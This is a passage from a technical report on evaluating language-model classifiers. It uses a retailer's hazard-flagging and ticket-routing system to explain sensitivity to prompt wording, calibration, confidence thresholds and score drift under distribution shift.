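| Jev | 87.4% | 70.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, restricted to the option letters | 67.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| Kev-4B | 44.6% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Jev was the most accurate model, but its accuracy changed by 24 points when the rule was reworded, more than any other typed decision model's in the test. The tickets were the same each time, and the margin of error on a median score like Jev's is only about three points. Jev's mistakes were never more than one level off. It handled anger and customer tier correctly but rated requests too high when the customer was neither locked out nor at risk of losing money.

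Kev-4B's median score is 12 points lower than Kev-9B's, but Kev-4B with its best wording beat Kev-9B with its worst. A retailer that writes a separate prompt for each candidate model may therefore end up comparing the prompts instead of the models.

Wording mattered much less on easier questions. Jev's accuracy at recognizing phishing emails stayed between 98.4% and 99.8% under all the ordinary wordings. The retailer's classifier will probably give the same answer for "the kettle caught fire" under any sensible prompt, but its answer for the watch strap that caused a rash may depend on the wording.

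The researchers also wrote misleading versions of the priority rule, which lowered Jev's accuracy further. In one version, they added that most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer. A well-meaning employee might write something similar in the hazard prompt, since 98% of the messages are harmless.

### When an option's name competes with its definition

Each option has a short name and a definition, and the two can conflict. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answer follows the name or the definition, using 1,200 yes-or-no questions from the Typed Decisions dataset. One question asks whether a record of an AI agent's actions needs human review. Normally "yes" means a human should inspect the run and "no" means no attention is warranted. Sun and colleagues swapped the names, so that "no" meant a human should inspect the run, and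 stated this in the input. A model that follows the definitions would choose the same definition as before and return the other name.

Jev chose a different definition on 32.5% of the questions. When the names were 0 and 1, the same swap changed 2.1% of its choices, close to the 1.3% that changed when Sun and colleagues ran identical requests twice.

The swap also made the ranking of cases worse. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581. For Laya, an open-weight model, it fell from 0.938 to 0.232, which means that Laya usually scored "no" cases above "yes" cases, and changing the threshold can't fix that. These AUC figures rely on labels from a small language model, but the share of changed choices doesn't depend on labels.

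Nobody would deliberately use "no" as the label for hazards, so this is an extreme test, but milder conflicts are common, such as a definition of "hazard" that includes allergic reactions.

Sun and colleagues suggest giving categories neutral names and putting all the meaning in the definitions. On yes-or-no questions, Jev's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two categories) was about 71% with either neutral or descriptive names. But on questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56% to 28%. The retailer could try neutral names for its hazard question but should be more cautious about using them for its twelve support teams.

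### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 12 versions of each prompt on six benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they first scored the open models by the probabilities assigned to the answer options. The accuracy of one open model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When they instead let the models write their answers and had another language model judge whether each matched the correct one, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point, and the ranking of the four open models became much more stable.

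If the retailer's classifier writes text, this is another reason to read the answers marked wrong before blaming the prompt.

The finding doesn't explain away Jev's 24 points, because a typed decision model doesn't write an answer that a better scoring method could recover. Software acts on the model's option probabilities, so when the wording changes them, the decision changes too.

Average accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change with the prompt. Hua and colleagues also had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC questions under all 12 prompts. On 14% of the questions, the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others, although overall accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, this happened on 48%.

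### Checks that need no labels

The retailer can run several consistency checks on thousands of unlabelled messages for a few dollars:

| Check | What the staff do | A published result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Send the same request twice | Jev changed 4 of 510 answers about contracts |
| Option order | Shuffle the options | Jev picked the first of six options 17.9% of the time, against 16.7% expected |
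| Negation | Ask the opposite question | Laya's accuracy at recognizing anger fell from 84% to 19% |
| Paraphrase | Restate the definition | Jev's accuracy on ticket priority ranged over 24 points |
| Neutral names | Replace "hazard" with a letter | Laya changed 52% of its answers on questions with three or more options |

The contract result comes from Tang and Zheng's audit, the last result from Sun and colleagues, and the others from *TypedBench*. The accuracy figures required labels, but the retailer doesn't need labels to check whether the answers change. With negation, the probabilities that a customer is angry and that the customer is calm should add up to one.

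Staff should start with repeated runs, which show how much the score varies when nothing is changed. They should also check that a paraphrase asks the same question as the original. Jev's accuracy on phishing emails fell from 99% to 76% when the question was changed to "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" Some of that drop may have occurred because the new question has a different meaning, since a cautious person might answer no for a legitimate email they couldn't verify.

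Inconsistency between versions gives a minimum error rate without any labeled messages. If two versions of a two-category classifier disagree on a share $d$ of messages, one of them must be wrong on each of those messages, so their average error rate is at least $d/2$. Jev's 32.5% disagreement rate therefore implies an average error rate of at least 16% over the two naming schemes.

A classifier can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that never flags anything passes every check in the table when the staff compare the definitions it chooses. A classifier can also miss the message about the phone whose back no longer closes under every wording. For a rare category, the overall rate of change can be misleading. Suppose two prompts each flag 6,700 of the month's messages, with 4,700 in common. They disagree on only 4% of all messages, but each leaves out 30% of the messages the other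 flags.

### Why the best of 20 prompts looks too good

Suppose the staff write 20 prompts, test them all on the same 200 labelled messages and keep the one with the highest score. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of each score is about 2.1 percentage points.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 94%, four points above its true score.

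In practice, the prompts share the same messages and mostly the same model, so they tend to fail on the same cases. An unusually easy set of messages raises all 20 scores together and gives no prompt an advantage. Only messages on which the prompts differ can produce a lucky winner. If any two prompts differ in correctness on a share $d$ of the messages, the expected excess of the best of $m$ prompts on $n$ messages is approximately

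$$c_m\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $c_m$ is 1.16 for 5 prompts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With independent errors, $d$ would be 18%, which gives the four points again. If the prompts differ on only 4.5% of the messages, the excess is two points. With two categories, $d$ is the same as the share of messages on which two prompts give different answers, so the staff can estimate it without labels.

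Choosing the best of several prompts inflates measured recall more, because recall is calculated only from the hazards. If the test set contains 40 hazards and any two prompts differ on 10% of them, the best of 20 prompts with a true recall of 90% will appear to have a recall of roughly 96%. The safety team would then expect 80 missed hazards a month when it should expect 200.

Trying several prompts is still worthwhile. Suppose their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of two points and they again differ by chance on about 4.5% of 200 messages. The winner will then score about 4.2 points above the average prompt, and about 3.3 of those points will reflect higher true accuracy. The retailer should use the winner but expect its true accuracy to be about 0.9 points below its score.

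### Redesigning the input after seeing the results

Trying many versions can also fit a classifier to the peculiarities of one dataset. *JEVQA* (Robitza, 2026) used Jev to predict the quality of compressed videos. It tested Jev on 1,936 versions of 22 short clips and checked the predictions against VMAF, an automatic score that compares a compressed video with the original. As Robitza redesigned the technical data sent to Jev, the predictions' correlation with VMAF rose from 0.576 to 0.641 and then to 0.797, all on the same videos.

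Most of this increase came from correcting a mismatch of units, not from luck. Two of the four video formats, VP9 and AV1, describe the strength of compression on a scale from 0 to 255, and the other two use a scale that ends at 51. In the first design, Jev predicted poor quality for a VP9 or AV1 value of 150, as if the maximum were 51. After Robitza converted everything to one scale, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.83 for VP9 and from 0.30 to 0.69 for AV1, and stayed the same for the other two formats.

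But the advantage of sending this detailed data did not carry over to a second dataset. On the first dataset, the detailed data scored 0.797, and a five-item description of each video (format, bitrate, width, height and frame rate) scored 0.737. On the second, which had 562 videos rated by people, the detailed data scored 0.787 and the short description 0.879. Robitza's explanation is that the encoder settings in the first dataset made weak compression go with high quality, while in the second a low-resolution video could be lightly compressed and still look bad on a large screen. Testing on more videos encoded the same way as the first set would not have exposed this problem.

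Robitza reported every version, including a later one that brought no improvement, so readers can judge the 0.797 score. Tang and Zheng found that at least seven of the 27 papers that evaluated a model had changed the design, the metric or a threshold after seeing results. One of these papers added its headline metric after the original evaluation.

### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

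The retailer may also use its classifier to compare groups. Suppose two kettle suppliers each cause 500 hazard reports. Customers of supplier A write about fires and burns, while customers of supplier B describe odd smells and loose parts. If the classifier catches 98% of reports with an obvious danger word and 78% of those without one, as in the keyword example, it will find 490 reports for A and 390 for B. Supplier A will look 26% worse, although the two are equally dangerous.

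Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 language models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from human labels.

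Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, averaging the error rates for cases with and without a real difference. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A high figure is expected with 90 or more combinations per task, since a false-positive rate of 5% would give nearly the same result if the combinations were independent. The rate for a single combination is more worrying, because GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none.

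When Baumann and colleagues used human labels where they had them and model labels for the rest, without any correction, the false-positive rate was still 30% to 38%. Statistical corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced it sharply, and one method reached the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the share of real differences that the analyses missed, by up to 60 percentage points.

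Human labels alone did best overall. With 100 of them, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the combined risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any of the corrections. Egami and colleagues similarly found that their correction was often only slightly more precise than human labels alone. The models tested are old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. The human labels also come from items on which annotators agreed, so the study doesn't cover disputed cases.

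Choosing a model by its benchmark score doesn't remove the problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models with accuracies above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. Some disagreement is to be expected, since two models that are each right on 70% of questions and err independently would disagree on at least 42%. In practice, it matters more whether the errors fall on one group more than another.

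They simulated a drug trial in which the true effect was 1.0. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels were about 94% accurate but gave estimates further from the truth. The estimate was 0.37 when the errors fell mostly on treated patients and 1.43 when they fell mostly on untreated patients.

Yang and Wang then had eight models score pupils' essays from a real trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. In a second study, about Russian television news, using some of the models reversed the original finding.

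### Keeping the final test clean

The simplest protection is to divide the labelled messages into a development set, for trying prompts, and a test set, which the staff use once at the end. With 600 labelled messages, they might use 200 for development and 400 for the test. If they instead chose among 20 prompts on all 600, the winner's score would be about 1.1 points too high, based on the earlier disagreement of 4.5%. The split removes this bias and widens the margin of error only from 2.4 to 2.9 points.

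Messages that report hazards are too scarce to divide so freely. But the development set doesn't have to be a fair sample, so the staff can fill it with messages from a keyword search, old complaints and invented cases, and save the random sample for the test. Messages about the same faulty kettle should go into the same set.

Before the final test, the staff should freeze everything that affects the answers: the model version, the prompt, the option names, the program that reads the answers and any threshold. If they rewrite the prompt because the result disappoints them, or paste a missed hazard from the test into it as an example, the test set has become a development set, and they need new messages for an unbiased score.

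*TypedBench* recommends reporting accuracy as a range over wordings. The retailer needs this range to compare models or to judge how editing the prompt might affect accuracy. To predict how many hazards it will miss next month, the retailer needs the score of the exact prompt it will use, even if that score is above or below the median. In both cases, the staff should choose the wordings before seeing any scores.

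*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller protocol, in which researchers label the same texts with several prompts, several models and repeated runs, then combine the results by a rule fixed in advance. In the paper's demonstrations, changes in wording, context or model moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Some of those changes altered the definition of the concept, so the upper figure doesn't measure the effect of rewording that keeps the definition the same.

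Finally, the staff should log every version they try, with its date, prompt, model and score. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting all tested combinations of model and prompt, and registering them before the analysis. For the retailer, a shared spreadsheet is enough. A manager who sees in it that the reported prompt was the best of 20 on the same 200 messages can estimate how many points to subtract from the score.

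## When can the classifier's own confidence be relied on?

If a classifier returns probabilities, software can act on the confident answers and send the rest to a person. The retailer might route a message automatically when the classifier gives its chosen team a probability of 0.97 and ask an employee when it gives 0.60. For this to work, answers given a probability of 0.97 have to be right about 97% of the time, or wrong answers at least have to get lower probabilities than right ones. A classifier can do well on one of these requirements and badly on the other.

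### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators group the answers into bins by confidence, which here means the probability of the chosen option. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

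Suppose a classifier routes 100 messages and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 0.95 | 50 | 46 | 92% | 3 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.05.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025, so lower scores are better. The table gives a Brier score of 0.149. (Many papers add up the squared differences for all the options, which doubles the score when there are two.)

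A classifier that gave 0.80 to every one of these answers would have an ECE of zero, because 80 of the 100 are right. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check, and its Brier score would be worse, at 0.160. The Brier score also rewards honest probabilities. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the classifier states $p$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

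which is lowest when $p = q$.

ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. In *General Decision Models*, the small open model Kev-0.8B had a lower ECE than Jev (0.043 against 0.053), although it answered only half of the questions correctly and Jev answered 78%. Jev had a much better Brier score (0.287 against 0.617, where lower is better).

### Why a calibrated classifier still shows an error

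Chance alone would produce an ECE close to the 0.05 in the table, so that value isn't evidence of miscalibration. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, 11 of the 20 answers with a confidence of 0.55 would be right on average, but in any one test it might be 9 or 13. The ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling out. With 20, 30 and 50 answers in the bins, the average gaps from chance are 8.8, 6.4 and 2.5 percentage points, which give an ECE of about 0.049.

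*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias grows as a model's true calibration error shrinks. A small test set therefore overstates calibration error most for the best-calibrated models. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) adds that the bias makes measured improvements in calibration unreliable.

*TypedBench* corrects for the bias by simulation. It keeps the confidences a model stated and draws random outcomes as if those confidences were exactly right, so an answer at 0.9 counts as right with probability 0.9. It averages the ECE over 200 such simulations to get the null ECE, then divides the model's real ECE by it. A perfectly calibrated model gets a ratio of 1 on average and up to about 1.5 by chance. On 500 questions, the null ECE ranged from 0.002 when the stated confidences were nearly certain to 0.049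 when they were widely spread. A raw ECE of 0.04 could therefore be entirely due to chance or twenty times what chance would produce, depending on the confidences the model stated.

The ratio doesn't measure how serious the miscalibration is, because the null ECE shrinks as the test grows. Jev was right every time when rating the urgency of phishing emails, and its calibration error was only 0.004 on a measure that doesn't use bins, but its ratio was 1.9. The retailer should look at the ECE as well as the ratio. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the relation between confidence and accuracy on one part of the data and the calibration error on another, so a poor estimate of that relation can make the error look smaller, never larger.

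### Conflicting findings on Jev

Researchers who tested the same version of Jev, 1.13, reached different conclusions:

| Questions | Result | Jev's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list, 22 public datasets (Deußer and colleagues) | ECE of 0.028 | Close to correct |
| One yes/no question per text, eight datasets (Deußer and colleagues) | Average probability of "yes" 46.5%, true share 51.8% | Slightly too low for "yes" |
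| Many yes/no questions per text (Deußer and colleagues) | Average probability of "yes" 20.9%, true share 4.1% | Much too high for "yes" |
| Support tickets and phishing emails (*TypedBench*) | All fitted temperatures below 1 | Too low for the chosen answer |

Question difficulty is part of the explanation. A classifier that is always right can't be overconfident, and any confidence below 100% makes it underconfident. Jev was right at least 98% of the time on five of the six main questions in *TypedBench*. The public datasets were harder, and Jev's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on 20 of the 22. Its ECE tended to be higher on datasets where its accuracy was lower. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one specialty. Jev was close to calibrated on exam questions but overconfident on case descriptions, though there were only 52 cases.

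Difficulty can't explain why Jev was underconfident on ticket priority, where it was right 87% of the time. The prompt for that question contains a rule that settles every answer. When the researchers removed the customer's tier, so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 89%. *General Decision Models* reports another test, in which Jev saw the counts of four labels and had to predict a hidden label. It picked the most common label all 100 times and gave it an average probability of 89%, but the true probability was 36%.

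Jev's probability seems to partly reflect how clearly one option beats the others, not just how likely that option is to be true. For the customer who writes "It gets really hot when I use it" without naming the product, Jev might return 0.9 when the message supports only 0.5.

The type of question matters too. In one of the datasets with many yes/no questions, Jev answered 28 for each text, one per emotion. It answers each question separately, so its answers don't reflect that usually only one or two emotions apply. The retailer asks only one question, but hazards are as rare as most of those emotions, so its staff should check whether Jev's hazard probabilities are too high.

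Wrong reference labels can make a calibrated classifier look overconfident. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, answers that are actually right 98% of the time match the labels only 93% of the time. Of the 22 datasets, Jev had its worst ECE (0.279) on Emotion, which has noisy hashtag labels. Qwen (0.249) and Gemma (0.401) also did badly there. *TypedBench* avoids this problem by computing its labels from rules.

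The ECE of 0.028 comes from pooling all the answers, and three large datasets supplied 63% of them. If every dataset counts equally, the average ECE is 0.061.

The retailer therefore has to measure calibration on its own question, and may need to correct each question separately. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compared shared and separate corrections for the open model Laya. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each group of questions lowered the average ECE to 0.073, or to 0.089 with only ten labelled items per group.

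Temperature scaling is less useful for Jev, which rounds its probabilities to two decimals. In Brom's test, about three quarters of Jev's answers had a probability of exactly 1.00, which temperature scaling cannot change.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Badly calibrated confidence can still show which answers to check. If a classifier gave a confidence of 0.6 to answers that were right 80% of the time, and 0.7 to answers that were right 95% of the time, its least confident answers would still be the ones most likely to be wrong. In *TypedBench*, Jev was underconfident, but its confidence separated wrong answers from right ones as well as or better than that of every other typed decision model on all six main questions.

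Brom measured this ranking with AUROC, which is another name for AUC. Here it compares the confidence of right and wrong answers instead of the scores of "yes" and "no" cases. On requests to a virtual assistant, Jev's AUROC was 0.91 in Portuguese and 0.89 in English.

Evaluators can also sort the answers by confidence and calculate accuracy on the most confident half. Deußer and colleagues found that this raised Jev's accuracy from 79.7% to 96.3% on Banking77's banking requests and from 58.5% to 73.3% on Emotion. If the retailer automated routing for the most confident half of its messages and the results resembled those on Banking77, about one in 27 automated messages would go to the wrong team.

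This measure is not very informative for a rare category. The most confident half of the hazard classifier's answers would be almost entirely about harmless messages, so the staff should check flagged and unflagged messages separately.

Answers with the same stated probability can also be right more often on one task than on another. In Brom's Portuguese test, 4 of the 728 answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00 were wrong. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, found 102 errors among 1,819 such answers to medical questions, about ten times the error rate in Brom's test. Only about 80% of the medical answers to which Jev gave 0.90 or above were right.

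Du and colleagues then asked a yes/no question about each option and rescaled the "yes" probabilities to add up to one. Answers at 0.90 or above were right 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of Jev. Part of this gain came from accepting only about 19% to 25% of answers, down from 40% to 42%. When they compared equal numbers of answers, accuracy still rose from about 95% to 99% on the most confident 5%, but by no more than 2.5 points on the most confident quarter. The method made another model, D3-27B, worse, so the retailer would have to test the method before using it.

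### Moving the threshold

If a classifier ranks examples well but its probabilities are off, changing the threshold can fix most of the problem. UNFAIR-ToS tests whether models can find eight kinds of unfair clause in sentences from terms of service. With a threshold of 0.5 for each kind, Jev had a micro-F1 of 0.50, computed from the pooled hits, misses and false alarms of all eight kinds. When Deußer and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind on 1,000 training examples and applied those thresholds unchanged to the test set, micro-F1 rose to 0.75.

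Tuning the threshold the same way changed nothing on the German consumer contracts, where Jev's F1 was 0.20, because the best threshold on the training examples was already 0.5. Jev also ranked void clauses against valid ones poorly (AUROC 0.78). On the prompt injections, Jev missed half at a threshold of 0.5 but ranked them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). A lower threshold would probably catch most of them, although the test had only 116 examples.

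### Choosing a threshold that keeps a promise

The retailer may want to promise its support teams that at least 95% of automatic routing decisions will be correct. If it labels a sample and chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers are right, it is relying on a point estimate and ignoring the margin of error. The true accuracy at that threshold is about as likely to be below 95% as above it.

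Brom tested this in 190 evaluations covering several tasks, languages and models. Each evaluation treated a set of labelled items as the whole population and drew thousands of samples from it. Brom used each sample to choose a threshold, then checked that threshold's true accuracy on the full set. It counted a method as failing an evaluation if the method clearly missed the target accuracy in more than 5% of the samples. The point estimate failed in 147 of the 190 evaluations.

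Confidence thresholds chosen from measured error rates can still allow more errors than permitted, though the excess is often small. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) found that the error rate exceeded the permitted rate in 51.7% of settings, by 1.17 percentage points on average.

Learn then Test, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, kept the promise in all 190 evaluations. For the retailer, it would work like this:

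1. Before looking at the labelled sample, the staff fix the target (95% accuracy), the risk of missing it that they accept (5%) and a list of thresholds.
2. They start with the strictest threshold and count the accepted answers, $n$, and the right ones among them, $c$.
3. They calculate how likely at least $c$ right answers would be if the true accuracy were only 95%.
4. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and they test the next lower one. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

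Suppose the staff label 500 messages:

| Threshold | Accepted | Right | Share right | Probability if true accuracy were 95% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 99% | 3.7% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 2.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 291 | 97% | 6.5% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.80 | 400 | 380 | 95% | Not tested | |

The point estimate would choose 0.80 and route 80% of the messages automatically. Learn then Test chooses 0.95 and routes 40%.

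Testing several thresholds doesn't raise the risk above 5%. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it first passes the strictest of the bad ones, and that happens at most 5% of the time. This argument assumes that the order is fixed in advance and that testing stops at the first failure.

A threshold can't pass with too few accepted answers, even if all of them are right. If the true accuracy were 95%, the probability of $n$ right answers in a row would be $0.95^n$, so the test requires

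$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

or 59 answers. A Bayesian version of the test, which begins by treating every accuracy as equally likely, needs 58. That starting assumption has the same effect as one extra right answer, so the condition becomes $0.95^{n+1} \le 0.05$. With one mistake, Learn then Test needs 93 answers, and a promise of 99% needs 299 without any mistakes. The staff should skip thresholds that accept too few answers to pass, because otherwise the procedure would stop before it began.

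The guarantee reduces the number of decisions the software can make automatically. In Brom's evaluations of Jev, the average number of automatic decisions per 1,000 fell from 659 with the point estimate to 478 with Learn then Test. For Laya without fine-tuning, it fell from 277 to 89. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Learn then Test could certify only 21.3% of policies when the error limit was 5%.

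The calculation also assumes that the labelled messages are independent and come from the same source as future ones. *ThinkJev* (2026) counts groups of related items instead of individual answers and scales the number of errors to match, so 200 accepted messages about 50 products would count as 50, too few to support a 95% guarantee. A change in the data can also invalidate the guarantee. In *Zuse* (2026), a threshold set for 5% errors let through 8.9% on another part of the data.

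For hazards, the retailer needs a promise about recall, the share of hazards that the classifier flags. Even if 99% of the 93,300 unflagged messages were harmless, the safety team could still be missing 933 hazards a month. The staff can test recall by using labelled hazards in place of accepted answers and starting from the lowest threshold, which flags the most messages. To promise 95% recall, they would need at least 59 labelled hazards, and with only 59 the classifier would have to catch every one.

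### When mistakes have different costs

If probabilities are calibrated, the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine the threshold. Suppose a missed hazard costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$. Flagging a message with hazard probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and leaving it unflagged costs $pM$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

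*TypedBench* used these costs for phishing emails. Jev's probabilities were too cautious, and nearly all of the legitimate emails had a phishing probability above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails. The cost per 10,000 decisions was 4,820 with the rule, compared with 3,200 for taking Jev's more probable answer and 4,860 for flagging every email. A larger test on 3,000 new emails showed that the extra cost came from a single email template, so this is weak evidence about phishing in general.

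The result on ticket priority is firmer: the rule raised Jev's total penalty from 1,080 to 2,300, an increase well outside the margin of error. The penalty was 2 for each level a ticket was placed too low and 1 for each level too high, so the rule moves a ticket up a level whenever the probability of a higher priority exceeds one third. Most of the tickets it moved had been at the correct level. For example, if Jev gives 0.60 to the correct level and 0.35 to the next one up, the rule picks the higher level, which is wrong.

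For Kev-4B, whose top answers were often wrong, the same rule cut the cost from 8,980 to 5,000. Jev was the most accurate model on this question and still had the lowest cost with the rule, but its cost would have been even lower if the software had ignored the probabilities.

The formula worked much better in Brom's test, where Jev was well calibrated. When a wrong automatic decision counted as ten human reviews, the formula's threshold gave an average loss of 0.248 reviews per message, compared with 0.234 for a threshold fitted to labelled data. When a wrong decision counted as 100 reviews, the fitted threshold depended on a handful of errors, and for a fine-tuned version of Laya it did worse than the formula, with an average loss of 0.90 reviews per message compared with 0.59.

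Rounding is also a problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a missed hazard were 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be about 0.1%, but Jev rounds every probability below 0.5% to 0.00.

The retailer doesn't need calibrated probabilities if it compares thresholds on labelled messages. Its current threshold catches 200 more hazards a month than the stricter one considered earlier but raises 3,920 more false alarms, or about 20 for each extra hazard. If each false alarm takes an employee a minute, the retailer has to decide whether catching one more hazard is worth about 20 minutes of staff time.

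## Will the score hold on real traffic?

Suppose the retailer tested its hazard classifier on January's messages and measured a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. By June, four things may have changed:

| Change | Example | Effect on January's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A faulty kettle doubles the number of hazard reports | Precision changes, even if recall and the false-positive rate don't |
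| Kind of input | The retailer starts selling electric scooters or opens a shop in Portugal | Recall and the false-positive rate may change |
| Meaning of the category | The safety team decides that allergic reactions count | The old labels no longer match the definition |
| Model | The vendor updates the hosted model | The same message may get a different answer |

A distribution shift is a difference between the test data and the data a classifier receives in use. Simple arithmetic can correct the score for a change in the prevalence of each class, but usually not for a change in the kind of input.

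### When hazards become more or less common

Precision depends on recall $r$, the false-positive rate $f$ and prevalence $p$. The classifier correctly flags a share $rp$ of all messages and wrongly flags a share $f(1-p)$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

For 100,000 messages, the retailer's classifier gives these results:

| Prevalence | Hazards caught | False alarms | Precision |
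|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 4% | 3,600 | 4,800 | 43% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |

In every row, the classifier flags 90% of hazards and 5% of harmless messages. With equal numbers of both, it catches 18 hazards for every false alarm. At a prevalence of 2%, there are 49 harmless messages for every hazard, so it catches 18 hazards for every 49 false alarms.

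A published precision or F1 is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence of the positive class in the test data. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish text, compares two ways of reporting results. One set of developers measured precision on production traffic that was about 97% benign, while *Baszta* measures F1 and false-positive rates on test sets that are 44% and 100% harmful. A classifier that flags broadly can score well on the harmful sets and poorly on the production traffic, so *Baszta* advises users to measure again at the prevalence in their own traffic.

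The table holds recall and the false-positive rate fixed as prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges exceptions. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows that the exceptions can be large. In one of its scenarios, a test's recall and false-positive rate both fell as the disease became rarer. If a disease becomes rarer because people are healthier overall, the remaining patients tend to have milder cases, which are easier to miss.

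The same can happen to the retailer. Its classifier catches 98% of the 1,200 reports that contain a word such as "fire" and 78% of the other 800, which gives an overall recall of 90%. If the retailer withdraws a kettle that caught fire and 600 of the reports with such words disappear, recall falls to 87%, although the classifier still catches the same share of each kind of report.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

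The safety team may want to know how many customers report hazards each month, including those the classifier misses. The flag rate of 6.7% is far too high an estimate, because most flags are false alarms. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical tests that solves this problem. If $q$ is the flag rate, then $q = rp + f(1-p)$, and solving for prevalence gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

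For the retailer, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that judge other models' answers, and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in $r$ and $f$. For a rare category, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. If the retailer measured that rate on 1,000 harmless messages, the paper's variance formula gives a prevalence of roughly 0.4% to 3.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.5%.

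The correction works under label shift, which means that prevalence changes but hazards and harmless messages are otherwise like those in the test. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased in this situation. But if recall or the false-positive rate has changed too, the correction gives a wrong answer. In each of these cases, true prevalence is still 2%:

| What changed | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
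|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate rose to 6% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| False-positive rate fell to 3% | 4.7% | −0.3% |
| Recall fell to 70% | 6.3% | 1.5% |

The fall in recall is the most dangerous case because the classifier now misses 600 hazards a month instead of 200, yet the estimate makes hazards look rarer. A negative estimate at least shows that something is wrong, unless the software replaces it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to match similar items in reviews of scientific papers, does this.

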